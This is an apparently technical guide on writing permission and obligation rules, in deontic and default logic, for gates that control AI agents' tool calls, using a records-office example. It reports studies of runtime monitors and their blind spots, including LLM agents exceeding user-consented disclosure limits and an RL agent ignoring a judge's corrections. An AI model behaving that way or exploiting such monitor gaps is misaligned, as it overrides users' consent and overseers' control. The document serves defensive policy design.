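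## Writing permissions: silence, explicit grants and exceptions

The languages described so far differ in how they treat a call that no rule covers. Cedar and AgenticRei deny it, AOPL classes it as underspecified, and standard deontic logic permits it. An office should choose one of these treatments before it installs its next tool.

### When no rule covers a tool

An action x is weakly permitted if O(¬x) does not follow from the rules in force, and strongly permitted if a rule explicitly grants it. A default-allow gate runs every weakly permitted call, while a default-deny gate runs only strongly permitted ones.

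Suppose the records office wrote its six rules before installing a seventh tool, share_link, which puts a file on the web and returns a public address. An agent proposes share_link(17), and record 17 contains personal data that the officer has not approved for export. If the office wrote rule 2 as a ban on calls to export_file, the rules yield O(¬export_file(17)) but not O(¬share_link(17)). Sharing the record is therefore weakly permitted, and a default-allow gate lets the call through, which publishes the record. A default-deny gate blocks the call because no rule grants share_link.

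If the new tool had been a harmless page counter, the verdicts would be the same, but default-deny would be the mistake. The gate's rules don't distinguish the two tools, so the choice of default depends on which error does more harm. A clerk who needs a tool will complain if a missing grant blocks it, but a missing ban lets data out, and nobody may notice. Security engineers have long preferred default-deny for this reason. With agents, it also guards against the model's own mistakes and discoveries. The gate in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) denies unlisted tools so that a misspelled tool name, or a tool the model has discovered for itself, cannot have side effects.

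Under default-deny, someone has to write every grant. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent typically has access to every tool, whether its task needs it or not, and that existing work on enforcement leaves open where the policy should come from. An administrator tired of refusals can grant everything, which brings back default-allow.

Default-deny can also block actions the agent is required to take. Rules 3, 4 and 6 require the agent to encrypt, delete and notify, but no rule grants encrypt_file, delete_record or notify_officer, so a gate that permits only explicitly granted actions would block all three. The author has to add these grants or let the gate derive permissions from duties.

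The runtime in *Agentao* (2026) can allow a call, deny it or prompt for confirmation. As a compromise, an office could use the prompt for unlisted tools when someone is there to answer. *ToolGuardian* (2026) offers another compromise by checking a tool before it becomes available. The check can refuse the tool, admit it with restrictions, admit it with a caution or admit it without restrictions. Restricted admission is meant for useful but risky tools, such as those that combine access to sensitive data with networking, and probably suits a tool like share_link.

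Writing grants down can be useful even under default-allow. In *Permission in Non-Monotonic Normative Reasoning*, Dong (2017) objects that weak permission does not distinguish actions that some reason supports from actions that no reason bears on. In Dong's example from Chinese tax law, a solar company may submit documents to get a lower tax rate. Under weak permission, the tax authority may submit them too, because nothing forbids it. Explicit grants also matter when the rules change. A lawmaker can ban a weakly permitted action just by adding the ban, but a ban on an explicitly granted action conflicts with the grant.

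### Three permissions in input/output logic

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre gave these distinctions exact definitions in 2003. Their input/output logic writes a duty as a pair (a, x), meaning "if a, then x is required". It derives further pairs from a set G of duties, and out(G) is the set of all derived pairs. Two typical steps are strengthening the condition, from (a, x) to (a ∧ b, x), and joining, from (a, x) and (a, y) to (a, x ∧ y). Explicit grants are pairs of the same form in a separate set, P. *Permissive and Regulative Norms in Deontic Logic*, by Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, extends the definitions to a family of such logics that allow different steps. For example, only some of them support reasoning by cases.

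**Negative permission** is weak permission given a condition. The agent has negative permission for x given a if (a, ¬x) is not in out(G). For example, it has negative permission to call share_link on record 17 because no duty forbids the call.

**Static positive permission** covers what follows from the duties together with at most one grant. Suppose G contains (medical, encrypt) and P contains (approved, export). Then:

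1. (approved ∧ medical, export), from the grant, by strengthening the condition.
2. (approved ∧ medical, encrypt), from the duty, in the same way.
3. (approved ∧ medical, export ∧ encrypt), by joining.

So the agent may export an approved medical file in encrypted form, although no rule grants exactly that. The definition also allows a derivation that uses no grant, so everything the duties require is permitted. A gate that uses static permission will therefore let the agent encrypt, delete and notify when it has to.

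**Dynamic positive permission** limits what the office can forbid later. The agent has dynamic permission for x given a if adding the ban (a, ¬x) to G would forbid something statically permitted. Rule 1 grants (handled, read), where "handled" means that the requesting clerk handles the case. Suppose someone proposes a ban on reading medical records, (medical, ¬read). Strengthening the condition gives (medical ∧ handled, ¬read), which contradicts what rule 1 grants. Reading medical records is therefore dynamically permitted, and the office cannot ban it outright without taking back part of rule 1. Dynamic permission is useful to whoever revises the rules, but a gate must not run a call on this basis, or a clerk from another department could have the agent read any medical record.

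Authors should check which other permissions a logic derives from a grant. If the logic closes its output under entailment, a grant to mail a copy and encrypt it yields a grant to mail a copy, which a poorly designed gate could apply to an unencrypted file. The problem is worse when rules contradict each other. If rule 5 grants the export of a person's own record and rule 2 forbids it, joining the two gives export ∧ ¬export, and closure under entailment then permits everything. Some logics in Olszewski and van der Torre's family avoid this by dropping that closure and joining two requirements only when they are consistent with each other and with the condition.

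### Permission as an exception to a ban

Olszewski and colleagues also define an obligation with exceptions, which holds if it follows from the duties and no strong permission allows the contrary. Under this definition, every grant overrides any ban it conflicts with. The office needs a more selective definition, because it wants the officer's approval to lift rule 2 but might not want a person's request to lift it.

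Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, attach priorities to individual rules. In their notation, rule 2 becomes:

```
r1: Personal(f)               =>O  ¬Export(f)
r2: Personal(f), Approved(f)  =>P  Export(f)
r2 > r1
```

The arrow =>O introduces an obligation and =>P a permission, and an opposing rule can defeat either one. Proving a permission requires an applicable rule that grants it and, for every applicable ban, a stronger applicable rule in favor of the action. With an approval on file, r2 applies and outranks r1, so the agent may export. Without one, r2 does not apply and the ban holds. The ban also holds when the approval database is down, since a condition counts as met only if it is among the known facts.

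Now delete the priority. With an approval on file both rules apply, and neither wins. The ban fails because r2 opposes it and no duty outranks r2. The permission fails as well, because r1 opposes it and nothing outranks r1. Exporting is then weakly but not strongly permitted, so a default-allow gate runs the call and a default-deny gate blocks it. (Two unranked duties that contradict each other also leave both actions weakly permitted, which causes trouble of its own.)

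An exception can also be written as a defeater, a rule that blocks a conclusion without supporting one of its own. "Personal and approved" would then block the ban on exporting, much as the second AOPL statement for rule 2 did. The author should not write the exception as a duty. Governatori and colleagues illustrate this with a road sign that allows U-turns at a traffic light. If the exception is an obligation that outranks the ban on U-turns, every driver who sees the sign has to make one. Likewise, every approval in the records office would make exporting mandatory.

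Unlike defeaters, permissive rules can rank several permissions. A rule might permit mailing a copy and, if that permission fails, exporting it. In a list of fallback duties, the next duty applies when the agent violates the one before it. Nobody can violate a permission, so the next permission applies only after the logic has refuted the one before it, for instance because a stronger rule bans mailing. Computing time for the whole system grows linearly with the size of the rule set.

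### Deriving bans from a list of grants

*From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators* (Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues, 2025) shows how a specification author can write only grants and derive the bans from them. The author supplies a finite list of explicit allowances. One possible state is at least as good as another if it satisfies every allowance that the other satisfies. The agent has implicit permission for x under condition c if x holds in at least one of the best states where c holds. x is prohibited under c if the author's assumptions imply permission for ¬x but not for x.

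Rule 2 takes two allowances, ¬export and approved → export. Assume that all four combinations of approval and export can occur:

| State | Allowances it satisfies |
|---|---|
| Not approved, not exported | Both |
| Not approved, exported | approved → export |
| Approved, not exported | ¬export |
| Approved, exported | approved → export |

Without approval, the best state is the one with no export, so exporting is prohibited. With approval, the two remaining states satisfy different allowances and neither is better, so the agent may export or refrain, which is what the officer's approval should mean. The prohibition is defeasible because adding allowances can remove it.

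No allowance mentions share_link, so the assumptions imply neither permission to use it nor permission to refrain. Using it is not prohibited either. Ciabattoni and colleagues call such actions tacitly permitted, but warn that an agent should not act on tacit permission alone. They also show why the logic should not prohibit whatever nobody has granted: that rule would prohibit both using share_link and not using it. Default-deny avoids this problem when it is a gate's policy, because a gate blocks only calls.

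Deciding whether a formula is valid in this framework is PSPACE-complete, and all known methods for such problems can take exponential time. The framework therefore looks better suited to checking a policy in advance than to deciding whether to allow each tool call as the agent makes it.

### Why two permissions do not make a third

Suppose the office lets the agent read a confidential record and lets it send external mail, but forbids it to do both in one run, written O(¬(read ∧ send)). In the acceptable runs the agent only reads, only sends, or does neither. P(read) is true because the agent reads in one acceptable run, and P(send) is true because it sends in another. P(read ∧ send) is false because no acceptable run contains both. Obligations combine under "and" because each holds in every acceptable run, but permissions may not, because each needs only one acceptable run and two permissions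 may rely on different ones. Static permission avoids combining permissions in this way by using one grant at a time.

Some logics do combine permissions. In Dong's system, an explicit permission must hold in every stable set of rules that the agent could follow, so two explicit permissions together permit both actions. Adding the joint ban on reading and sending removes both permissions, because some stable sets then contain only the grant to read and others only the grant to send.

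A gate that checks calls one at a time never evaluates whether they are permitted in combination. If read_record(17) and a later send_mail call each have a grant, the gate allows both.

Making the rule depend on the trace fixes this. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes the standard device, an automaton with two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. After that, it accepts every step except a send. A gate can implement this by storing a single bit. In temporal notation, the rule is □(send → ¬◆read), where "read" means reading a confidential record. This rule is also fairer than a ban on doing both, because it lets the agent send a message first and read the record afterwards.

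Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, compared per-call and cumulative guards on a calendar task where each disclosure was acceptable but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. Without a guard, an agent running on Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each call to the declared purpose, it did so in 20 of 60, which is no measurable improvement. A guard that kept a running total reduced the number to zero and blocked none of the harmless control runs. The per-call result is more informative than the zero, which is unsurprising because the cumulative guard enforced the same limit that was being measured. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit under any guard.

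Schneider's automaton is crude for office work because, after one confidential read, the agent can't even email a public leaflet. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) instead track data by giving each value a sensitivity label. A result computed from several values takes the highest label among them. The mail tool accepts only public data, so the agent can send the leaflet but can't send a summary of the confidential record unless a trusted function has first removed the confidential fields.

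Their work also shows that widening one grant can remove a permission the agent already had. Suppose the agent may delete records 17 and 18 once each, and the gate checks the grant for 18 before the grant for 17. The office then widens the first grant to cover one deletion of either record. If the agent deletes 17 first, it uses up the widened grant, and the remaining grant doesn't cover 18. The agent could, however, delete 17 again. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote a checker for such revisions and tried it on 51 examples. It certified all 21 that kept every existing workflow intact and none of the 30 that broke one.

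Some violations can't be detected from a single trace, even a complete one. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers ten o'clock in a run where a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, but eleven in a run where that slot is a confidential interview. Either offer is permissible alone, but together they show that the reason affected the choice. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm has to pass both. Schneider had made the same point about information flow in general, which depends on what would have happened in other runs.

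Pandey and colleagues had nine language models judge such runs step by step, with 30 trials each. Eight never blocked anything, and the ninth intervened in 3 trials, about as rarely as on harmless runs. When the models saw both runs side by side, eight caught the violation every time and one caught it in 17 of 30 trials. An office that cannot compare runs can still prevent the leak by giving the assistant only the free and busy times, but then the assistant cannot use the reasons for legitimate purposes either.

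## Writing obligations as default rules and working out what follows

A grant specifies what an agent may do, but the agent's obligations usually depend on rules with exceptions, such as the ban on exporting personal data without the officer's approval. Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, defines exactly what follows from a set of such rules. Some sets support two incompatible answers, and some support none.

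### The parts of a default rule

A default rule has the form B : C₁, …, Cₙ / D. The agent must know the prerequisite B. The justifications C₁ to Cₙ only have to be consistent with what it knows. If both conditions hold, it draws the conclusion D. Rule 2 of the records office becomes

Personal : ¬Approved / ¬Export

The ban therefore applies whenever the gate has no proof of approval. The conclusion ¬Export stands for a duty not to export, while Personal and Approved stand for facts. Reiter's logic does not distinguish duties from facts, which will cause problems.

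In a normal rule, the only justification is the conclusion, as in Expired : Delete / Delete. In a semi-normal rule, the justification implies the conclusion but may include further conditions, as in Expired : Delete ∧ ¬Hold / Delete. The export ban above is neither, because ¬Approved does not imply ¬Export.

Normal rules behave best, but they can lead to unwarranted conclusions. *A Tutorial on Default Logics* (Antoniou, 1999) gives the example of Bill, who dropped out of high school. Dropouts are typically adults, and adults typically have jobs, so two normal rules lead to the conclusion that Bill has a job. The exception belongs in the justification, as in the export ban: Adult : Employed ∧ ¬Dropout / Employed.

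Defaults can also express caution. Courts presume innocence because a wrong conviction is so bad, whatever the odds of guilt. Similarly, the office can use the default File : Personal / Personal to presume that an unclassified file contains personal data. This closes the gap in the Cedar and Rego versions of rule 2, which don't apply the ban to unclassified files.

A rule can have justifications that contradict each other. The rule File : Personal, ¬Personal / AskOfficer applies only when the agent doesn't know whether the file contains personal data. The contradiction doesn't prevent the rule from applying, because the logic checks each justification separately.

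### Extensions as fixed points

Whether a justification is consistent with everything the agent concludes depends on the final set of conclusions, which nobody has yet. Reiter's definition therefore starts from a guess. Let W be the facts, R the rules and E a candidate set of conclusions. Then Λ(E) is the smallest set that

- contains W,
- contains whatever follows logically from its own members, and
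- contains D whenever R has a rule B : C₁, …, Cₙ / D with B in Λ(E) and none of ¬C₁, …, ¬Cₙ in E.

E is an extension if E = Λ(E). In other words, someone who tests the justifications against E derives exactly E.

This condition stops an agent from avoiding a duty by assuming, without support, that the duty doesn't apply. Suppose the only fact is Medical and the only rule is Medical : Encrypt / Encrypt. The candidate containing Medical, ¬Encrypt and their consequences includes the fact, and the rule cannot apply to it because ¬Encrypt contradicts the justification. But nothing supports ¬Encrypt, so Λ of this candidate contains only Medical and its consequences, and the candidate is not an extension. The only extension contains Encrypt.

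### Finding the extensions by hand

Antoniou's tutorial gives a procedure that finds exactly Reiter's extensions without guessing:

1. Put the facts and everything that follows from them into a set called In. Start another set, Out, with nothing in it.
2. Pick an unused rule whose prerequisite is in In and whose justifications In does not contradict. Add its conclusion to In, along with anything that now follows. Add the negation of each justification to Out.
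3. If In and Out now share a formula, abandon the branch, because the conclusions have refuted an assumption behind one of them.
4. Otherwise return to step 2. When no unused rule applies, In is an extension.
5. Go back to each point where another rule was available and try that one.

Here is a theory of four rules for the records office. The symbol ⊤ stands for a statement that is always true.

```
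ASSUME:  ⊤ : ¬Approved / ¬Approved
BAN:     Personal ∧ ¬Approved : ¬Export / ¬Export
PURGE:   Expired : Delete / Delete
KEEP:    Hold : ¬Delete / ¬Delete
```

ASSUME and BAN together do the work of the single export rule above, which makes all four rules normal. Record 17 contains personal data, its retention period has ended, and it is under a litigation hold, so W = {Personal, Expired, Hold}. One branch runs as follows:

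| Rule applied | Added to In | Added to Out |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | Personal, Expired, Hold | |
| ASSUME | ¬Approved | Approved |
| BAN | ¬Export | Export |
| PURGE | Delete | ¬Delete |

BAN could not be applied at the start because its prerequisite includes ¬Approved, which only ASSUME supplies. KEEP's prerequisite is met, but its justification is contradicted by Delete, which is now in In. No applicable rule remains and the two sets have no formulas in common, so In is an extension.

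Applying KEEP instead of PURGE at the same point adds ¬Delete to In, which blocks PURGE and produces another extension. ASSUME and BAN don't interact with the other two rules, so the remaining orders lead to the same two sets. A set that contains neither Delete nor ¬Delete is not an extension, because both PURGE and KEEP would apply when tested against it, and Λ would contain a contradiction.

The export ban is in both extensions, so it holds on both the credulous and the sceptical reading. Delete is in one extension and ¬Delete is in the other, so both duties hold on the credulous reading and neither holds on the sceptical one. The office still has to decide how its agent should treat such a conflict.

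If the officer approves the export, Approved is added to the facts. ASSUME then no longer applies, so BAN's prerequisite cannot be derived and ¬Export is no longer in either extension. Standard deontic logic could not produce this result because it is monotonic, which means that adding a fact never removes a conclusion.

### Horty's theory of reasons

The philosopher John Horty treats default rules as reasons, so X → Y means that X is a reason for Y. His rules are normal, and he uses a priority ordering for much of what Reiter's logic handles with extra justifications. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) sets out the definitions for a scenario S, which is any set of rules that an agent might accept. Prem(r) and Conc(r) are the premise and conclusion of a rule r, Conc(S) is the set of conclusions of the rules in S, ⊢ means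 "entails", and r < r′ means that r′ has priority over r.

```
Triggered(S)  = { r : W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(r) }
Conflicted(S) = { r : W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ ¬Conc(r) }
Defeated(S)   = { r : some r′ in Triggered(S) has r < r′
                      and W ∪ {Conc(r′)} ⊢ ¬Conc(r) }
Binding(S)    = the rules in Triggered(S) that are in neither
                Conflicted(S) nor Defeated(S)
```

A rule is triggered if the facts and the accepted conclusions establish its premise. It is conflicted if they contradict its conclusion, and defeated if a triggered rule of higher priority contradicts its conclusion. A scenario S is acceptable, or "proper", if S = Binding(S), meaning that accepting the rules in S gives the agent reason to accept exactly those rules.

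Suppose the office decides that a litigation hold outweighs the retention schedule, PURGE < KEEP. The two sets of rules that produced extensions before now fare differently:

| S | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSUME, BAN, PURGE | all four | KEEP | PURGE | ASSUME, BAN |
| ASSUME, BAN, KEEP | all four | PURGE | PURGE | ASSUME, BAN, KEEP |

Only the scenario with KEEP reproduces itself, so the agent must retain the record and must not export it. Without the priority, nothing would be defeated and both scenarios would be proper. When the hold ends, KEEP is no longer triggered and cannot defeat anything, so the duty to delete returns without any change to the rules.

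The equation S = Binding(S) can be satisfied by rules that are triggered only by each other. Suppose a duty to log an event is a reason to notify the officer (Log → Notify), and a duty to notify the officer is a reason to log the event (Notify → Log). In a scenario with both rules, each triggers the other, although no fact calls for either action. Horty's full definition excludes this by requiring that the agent can reach the accepted rules step by step from the facts, as Antoniou's procedure does.

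A triggered rule can defeat a weaker one even if a stronger rule defeats it. Suppose KEEP required the agent to retain the record and seal it, and a stronger rule forbade sealing. The stronger rule would defeat KEEP, but KEEP would still defeat PURGE, leaving the agent with no duty to delete the record or retain it. Splitting KEEP into one rule about retaining and another about sealing solves the problem.

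### Theories without an extension

The simplest theory without an extension has no facts and one rule, ⊤ : p / ¬p, or "if p is consistent, conclude not-p". Nothing contradicts p at the start, so the rule applies. Applying it puts ¬p into both In and Out, so the branch fails. The agent can't ignore the rule, because an extension must contain the conclusion of every rule that applies to it.

Nobody would write this on purpose, but ordinary wording can produce it. "Encrypt every medical file that is not already encrypted" might become

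ENCRYPT: Medical : ¬Encrypted / Encrypted

The conclusion of ENCRYPT contradicts its own justification. If record 17 is a medical record and the office adds ENCRYPT to the four rules, both extensions disappear. The export ban is lost too, though the ban is unrelated to encryption. A gate that blocks exports if some extension contains ¬Export will then allow the export. On the sceptical reading, every statement trivially holds in all extensions when there are none, so every action is both required and forbidden. A gate should therefore check that an extension exists and block calls when there is none.

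Reiter proved that a theory with only normal rules always has an extension. Such theories are also semi-monotonic, which means that adding a rule can enlarge an existing extension but never removes anything from it. The new rule may still create another extension that conflicts with the existing one, so a duty that held in every extension may no longer hold in all of them.

Priorities can cause the same problem even when all the rules are normal. Suppose a request for a copy is a reason to export it, Requested → Export, and a higher-priority rule is Export ∧ Personal → ¬Export. The duty to export triggers the ban, which defeats the duty, but without the duty nothing triggers the ban, so no scenario reproduces itself. Writing the ban as Personal → ¬Export removes the loop. As with ENCRYPT, the mistake was to use a statement about what the agent must do in place of a statement about what has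 happened.

### Łukaszewicz's modified extensions

Antoniou describes two attitudes to theories that have no extensions. One is that a nonsensical theory should have no answer, just as nobody blames a programming language for a bug in a program. The other is that the logic should tolerate faults, because rules often come from many sources and may cause trouble only in combination. An office will probably want the strict attitude when it tests its rules and the tolerant one while an agent is running.

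In Witold Łukaszewicz's 1988 variant, the procedure stops when every way of continuing a branch would make it fail, and it accepts the current In as a modified extension. Every theory has at least one modified extension, every extension in Reiter's sense is also a modified extension, and semi-monotonicity holds for all rules. With ENCRYPT added, the office's theory again yields the two earlier sets of duties. ENCRYPT has no effect, and the office gets no warning of this.

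The variant can also accept sets that Reiter's definition rightly rejects. Antoniou illustrates this with a choice between going fishing and sleeping late, and the same pattern can appear in a retention policy:

```
Lawsuit : Hold / Hold
Expired : Delete ∧ ¬Hold / Delete
```

The office presumes that a record in an active lawsuit is under a hold, and it deletes expired records unless there is a hold. For an expired record in an active lawsuit, Reiter's only extension contains Hold and no duty to delete. If the agent applies the deletion rule first, the presumption then refutes that rule's justification and the branch fails. Łukaszewicz's procedure instead stops this branch before applying the presumption and accepts a set containing Delete. A credulous agent could then destroy evidence that the office presumes is protected.

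### The cost of computing an answer

Georg Gottlob showed in 1992 that deciding whether a statement is in at least one extension is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and that deciding whether it is in all of them is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Both results hold even if every rule is normal. These classes are one level above NP and co-NP. Roughly, a program may have to search exponentially many selections of rules and solve NP-hard problems to check each one.

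The office's rules are much easier to compute with. Each fact and conclusion is a single statement or its negation, so a program can test consistency by looking up the opposite statement. No branch of a normal theory fails, so the program can find one extension quickly by applying rules in any order. Listing every extension can still take a long time, since ten independent conflicts like the one over deletion produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. Ranking the two rules in each conflict would leave only one extension.

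### Separate rules for beliefs, obligations and permissions

Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, avoid mixing facts with duties by using separate sets of rules for facts, obligations and permissions. All the rules have the form B : C₁, …, Cₙ / D. The agent first forms its beliefs by computing a modified extension of the default rules about facts. It then applies the obligation rules, checking a factual condition against its beliefs and a deontic one against the duties derived so far. A rule applies if its constraints (the counterpart of justifications) are consistent with the duties and remain so as further rules apply. Permission rules work in the same way. Every obligation rule also counts as a permission rule, so the agent is permitted to do anything it is obliged to do.

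Under the belief rule Medical : ¬Encrypted / ¬Encrypted, the agent presumes that a medical file is unencrypted. Under the obligation rule Medical ∧ ¬Encrypted : Encrypted / Encrypted, it must then encrypt the file. These conclusions don't conflict because the first is a belief and the second is an obligation.

The paper's main device is a pair of control sets, T and S, attached to each line of a derivation. T lists what must be derivable, and S lists what must not be. Each use of a rule adds its condition to T and the negation of each constraint to S. Suppose ASSUME is a belief rule and BAN an obligation rule. Leaving out the trivial ⊤, a derivation of the export ban for record 17 then carries

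```
T:  Personal ∧ ¬Approved (fact)
S:  Approved (fact), Export (duty)
```

The derivation is a proof only if, at every line, everything in T follows and nothing in S does. Otherwise, Piazza and Sabatini call it a paraproof. Once the officer's approval is among the facts, the derivation of the ban becomes a paraproof, and an auditor can see why from the entry "Approved" in S.

One of their examples resembles Bill's case but adds duties. Mary is an adult, and adults have jobs by default unless they are university students. Anyone with a job must file an income-tax form, and any university student must pay a tuition fee. If the agent knows only that Mary is an adult, it can prove that she must file the form. If it also knows that she is a university student, that derivation becomes a paraproof, and it can prove that she must pay the fee.

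The central theorem is that a statement has a proof exactly when it belongs to at least one modified extension of the default theory. Piazza and Sabatini extend this to obligations and permissions, so the proofs match the credulous reading. If an expired record is under a hold, the agent can prove both that it must delete the record and that it must not. A derivation that joins the two conclusions is called a paraproof. Piazza and Sabatini defend the credulous reading by arguing that a sceptical agent would discard viable obligations too early. This is a good reason to use the credulous reading to list the duties an agent has to weigh, but a weak reason to let a gate use it to approve an irreversible deletion.

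The proofs also have the same problem with presumed holds. The check on S covers only the facts and the conclusions of rules that the derivation uses. In the lawsuit example, a derivation of Delete never uses the presumption of a hold, so it passes the check and counts as a proof. An office can prevent this by recording the hold as a fact, because every derivation is checked against the facts.

Offices should be equally careful with an optional rule for reasoning from ends to means. In the paper's example, people ought not to pollute and cycling does not pollute, so the rule yields an obligation to cycle. In the records office, the agent must not export file 17 and deleting the file would prevent that, so the rule would yield an obligation to delete it, unless the derivation also included a duty to keep it.

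### A learning agent with a default theory

If an agent can learn default rules from corrections, nobody has to write them all in advance. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposed this for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. A theory like Horty's would generate a shield, a filter that blocks the agent's forbidden actions much as a gate blocks tool calls. Dargasz built an agent along these lines and tested it in a simulated grid world, where it delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the water and drown unless the agent pulls them out. The agent can also push people off the bridge by colliding with them.

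The agent starts with no moral rules. When it acts wrongly, a "moral judge" returns the duty it should have followed and the fact that was the reason for it. In the experiments the judge was a program with fixed rules, though a person could take the role. The agent adds the reason and the duty as a default rule and ranks it above every rule it had just acted on. It learned two rules this way:

```
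PersonOnBridge → DoNotPush
PersonInWater  → Rescue
```

The judge also taught it to rank the duty to rescue above the ban on pushing.

At each step the agent lists the relevant facts and checks whether any single action fits all its duties. If none does, it adds ¬(DoNotPush ∧ Rescue) to W. It then computes the proper scenarios and picks one at random if there are several. If the agent has a duty to rescue, a neural network trained for rescues takes control. If its only duty is not to push, the delivery network stays in control, and the shield uses a third network to remove moves likely to push someone.

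In 1,000 test episodes the agent always delivered the package, and it carried out a rescue in all 631 episodes where someone was in the water. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times, the same as the number of episodes in which its duties conflicted, so it did what the ranking required.

It is less clear whether the ranking was a good one. Dargasz also trained an agent without explicit rules, using a method that combines moral and practical goals into one weighted reward. This agent made a rescue in all 874 episodes that needed one and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait a moment for the person on the bridge to move and still reach the swimmer in time. It had also learned where people fell in, and it had more rescues to make because it waited there instead of delivering its package first.

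Dargasz argues that putting rescue first is still sound if the judge doesn't know how long a swimmer will last or whether a collision will push someone in. How well a fixed ranking works depends heavily on those unknowns. Dargasz started 1,000 episodes in a state of conflict, with a 50% chance that a collision would push the person in. When the swimmer had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent made 761 rescues and pushed people 456 times. With a 30% chance of drowning, it made only 413 rescues and still pushed people 450 times. The agent kept the same priorities in both cases because the default rules contain no probabilities.

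The method of learning priorities may also scale poorly. Each correction ranks a rule above every rule the agent had just acted on, including those that had no part in the mistake. This is harmless with two rules, but in the records office, a correction about a litigation hold could also place KEEP above the export ban.

Correct reasoning did not guarantee the behaviour the judge expected. The judge wanted the agent to stay off the bridge while someone else was crossing. The network behind the shield had been penalised only for pushes, so it let the agent walk right up to people. The agent already had the right rule and ignored the judge's repeated objections.

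The shield caused a different failure when a motionless person blocked one of two bridges. An agent trained without the shield had learned to take the blocked bridge. With the shield on, it kept trying to enter that bridge and delivered nothing in 1,000 episodes. After training with the shield on, it took the other bridge and delivered the package every time without pushing anyone.

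## Deciding what the agent must do when obligations conflict

The person named in record 17 asks the office to erase it. One office rule obliges the agent to delete a record on such a request. But record 17 is under a litigation hold, and another rule forbids the agent to delete a record under a hold. European data protection law settles this conflict by exempting data that someone needs for a legal claim from the right to erasure. The office's own rules contain no such exemption, so the agent cannot obey both.

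### Deontic explosion

*Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'* (Goble 2009) observes that conflicts like this seem commonplace. Standard deontic logic rules them out, because its axiom D, O(x) → ¬O(¬x), makes O(Delete) and O(¬Delete) contradict each other. D is also known as the "No Conflicts" axiom (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Deontic Logic*).

Dropping D is not enough, because inheritance and aggregation do not depend on it:

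1. O(Delete), from the erasure request.
2. O(¬Delete), from the hold.
3. O(Delete ∧ ¬Delete), from 1 and 2 by aggregation.
4. (Delete ∧ ¬Delete) → x is a theorem, whatever x is.
5. O(x), from 3 and 4 by inheritance.

For example, x could be the statement that the agent mails the record to a newspaper. Logicians call this result deontic explosion. Every action and every omission becomes obligatory, so nothing is permitted under the standard definition of permission. Without D, there may be no acceptable world in the possible-worlds model, and every statement then trivially holds in all acceptable worlds.

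A logic can block the derivation at line 3, 4 or 5. Paraconsistent logics block it at line 4, because in them a contradiction does not imply everything. Other logics restrict inheritance or aggregation. Without any aggregation, the agent could not combine its duty to encrypt record 17 with its duty not to export it. A milder restriction lets the agent combine two duties only when they are consistent with each other.

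### Van Fraassen's puzzle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen considered the milder restriction in 1973 and found it surprisingly hard to state. Suppose the agent must report a data breach by mail or through the regulator's portal, and another rule forbids it to use mail. Obviously it should use the portal. The logic needs both principles to reach that conclusion:

```
O(Mail ∨ Portal), O(¬Mail)
O(Portal ∧ ¬Mail)     by consistent aggregation
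O(Portal)             by inheritance
```

But the same two principles, applied to record 17 in a different order, bring the explosion back. Let Leak stand for mailing the record to a newspaper:

```
O(Delete)
O(Delete ∨ Leak)      by inheritance
O(Leak ∧ ¬Delete)     by consistent aggregation with O(¬Delete)
O(Leak)               by inheritance
```

No step combines inconsistent duties. The derivation works for anything consistent with keeping the record, and if it starts from O(¬Delete) instead, it works for anything consistent with deleting the record.

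To solve this, *Two-Phase Deontic Logic* (van der Torre and Tan, 2000) proposes combining obligations before weakening them. The rules as written are phase-1 obligations, which the agent may combine but not weaken. It can then turn any result into a phase-2 obligation, which it may weaken but no longer combine. The portal derivation is still allowed because it follows this order. The derivation of Leak is blocked because it has to weaken O(Delete) before combining it with O(¬Delete).

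Van Fraassen asked whether a logic of ought-statements could capture this reasoning by itself or would also need a language for the imperatives behind those statements. Default logic has such a language, because it keeps the rules separate from the conclusions drawn from them. With the two reporting rules, the only extension contains Portal. Adding the two rules about record 17 produces two extensions, but both contain Portal and neither contains Leak, so the conflict over that record doesn't affect the reporting duty.

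This protection depends on keeping derived duties out of the rule base. If an engineer stores the derived duty "delete the record or leak it" as a rule, the extension in which the agent keeps the record will also require the agent to leak it.

### What the two extensions require

The new rule can be written as ERASE, ErasureRequest : Delete / Delete. Together with KEEP from the previous section, it again produces one extension with Delete and one with ¬Delete. Horty distinguishes two ways to derive duties from such extensions. Under the conflict account, which is the credulous reading, the agent ought to delete the record and ought to keep it, though no extension requires it to do both at once. Under the disjunctive account, which is the sceptical reading, neither duty holds, but the weaker duty "delete or don't delete" does, because it follows from each of the two conclusions and is therefore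 in both extensions.

That disjunction is a tautology and gives the agent no guidance. The disjunctive account can help with a different conflict. After a break-in, a server in the records office is failing. One rule requires the agent to restore the service, which means reinstalling the software over the old disk. Another requires it to preserve the disk as evidence by taking it offline and sealing it.

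```
Outage → Restore
BreakIn → Preserve
W = { Outage, BreakIn, ¬(Restore ∧ Preserve) }
```

One extension contains Restore and the other contains Preserve, so both contain Restore ∨ Preserve. This rules out the third option of leaving the machine running, because the service would stay down while new log entries overwrote the evidence.

| Reading | Erasure request and hold | Outage and break-in |
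|---|---|---|
| Credulous (conflict account) | Delete, and don't delete | Restore, and preserve |
| Sceptical, single statements only | No duty | No duty |
| Sceptical with disjunctions (disjunctive account) | Delete or don't delete, which is empty | Restore or preserve, which forbids doing neither |

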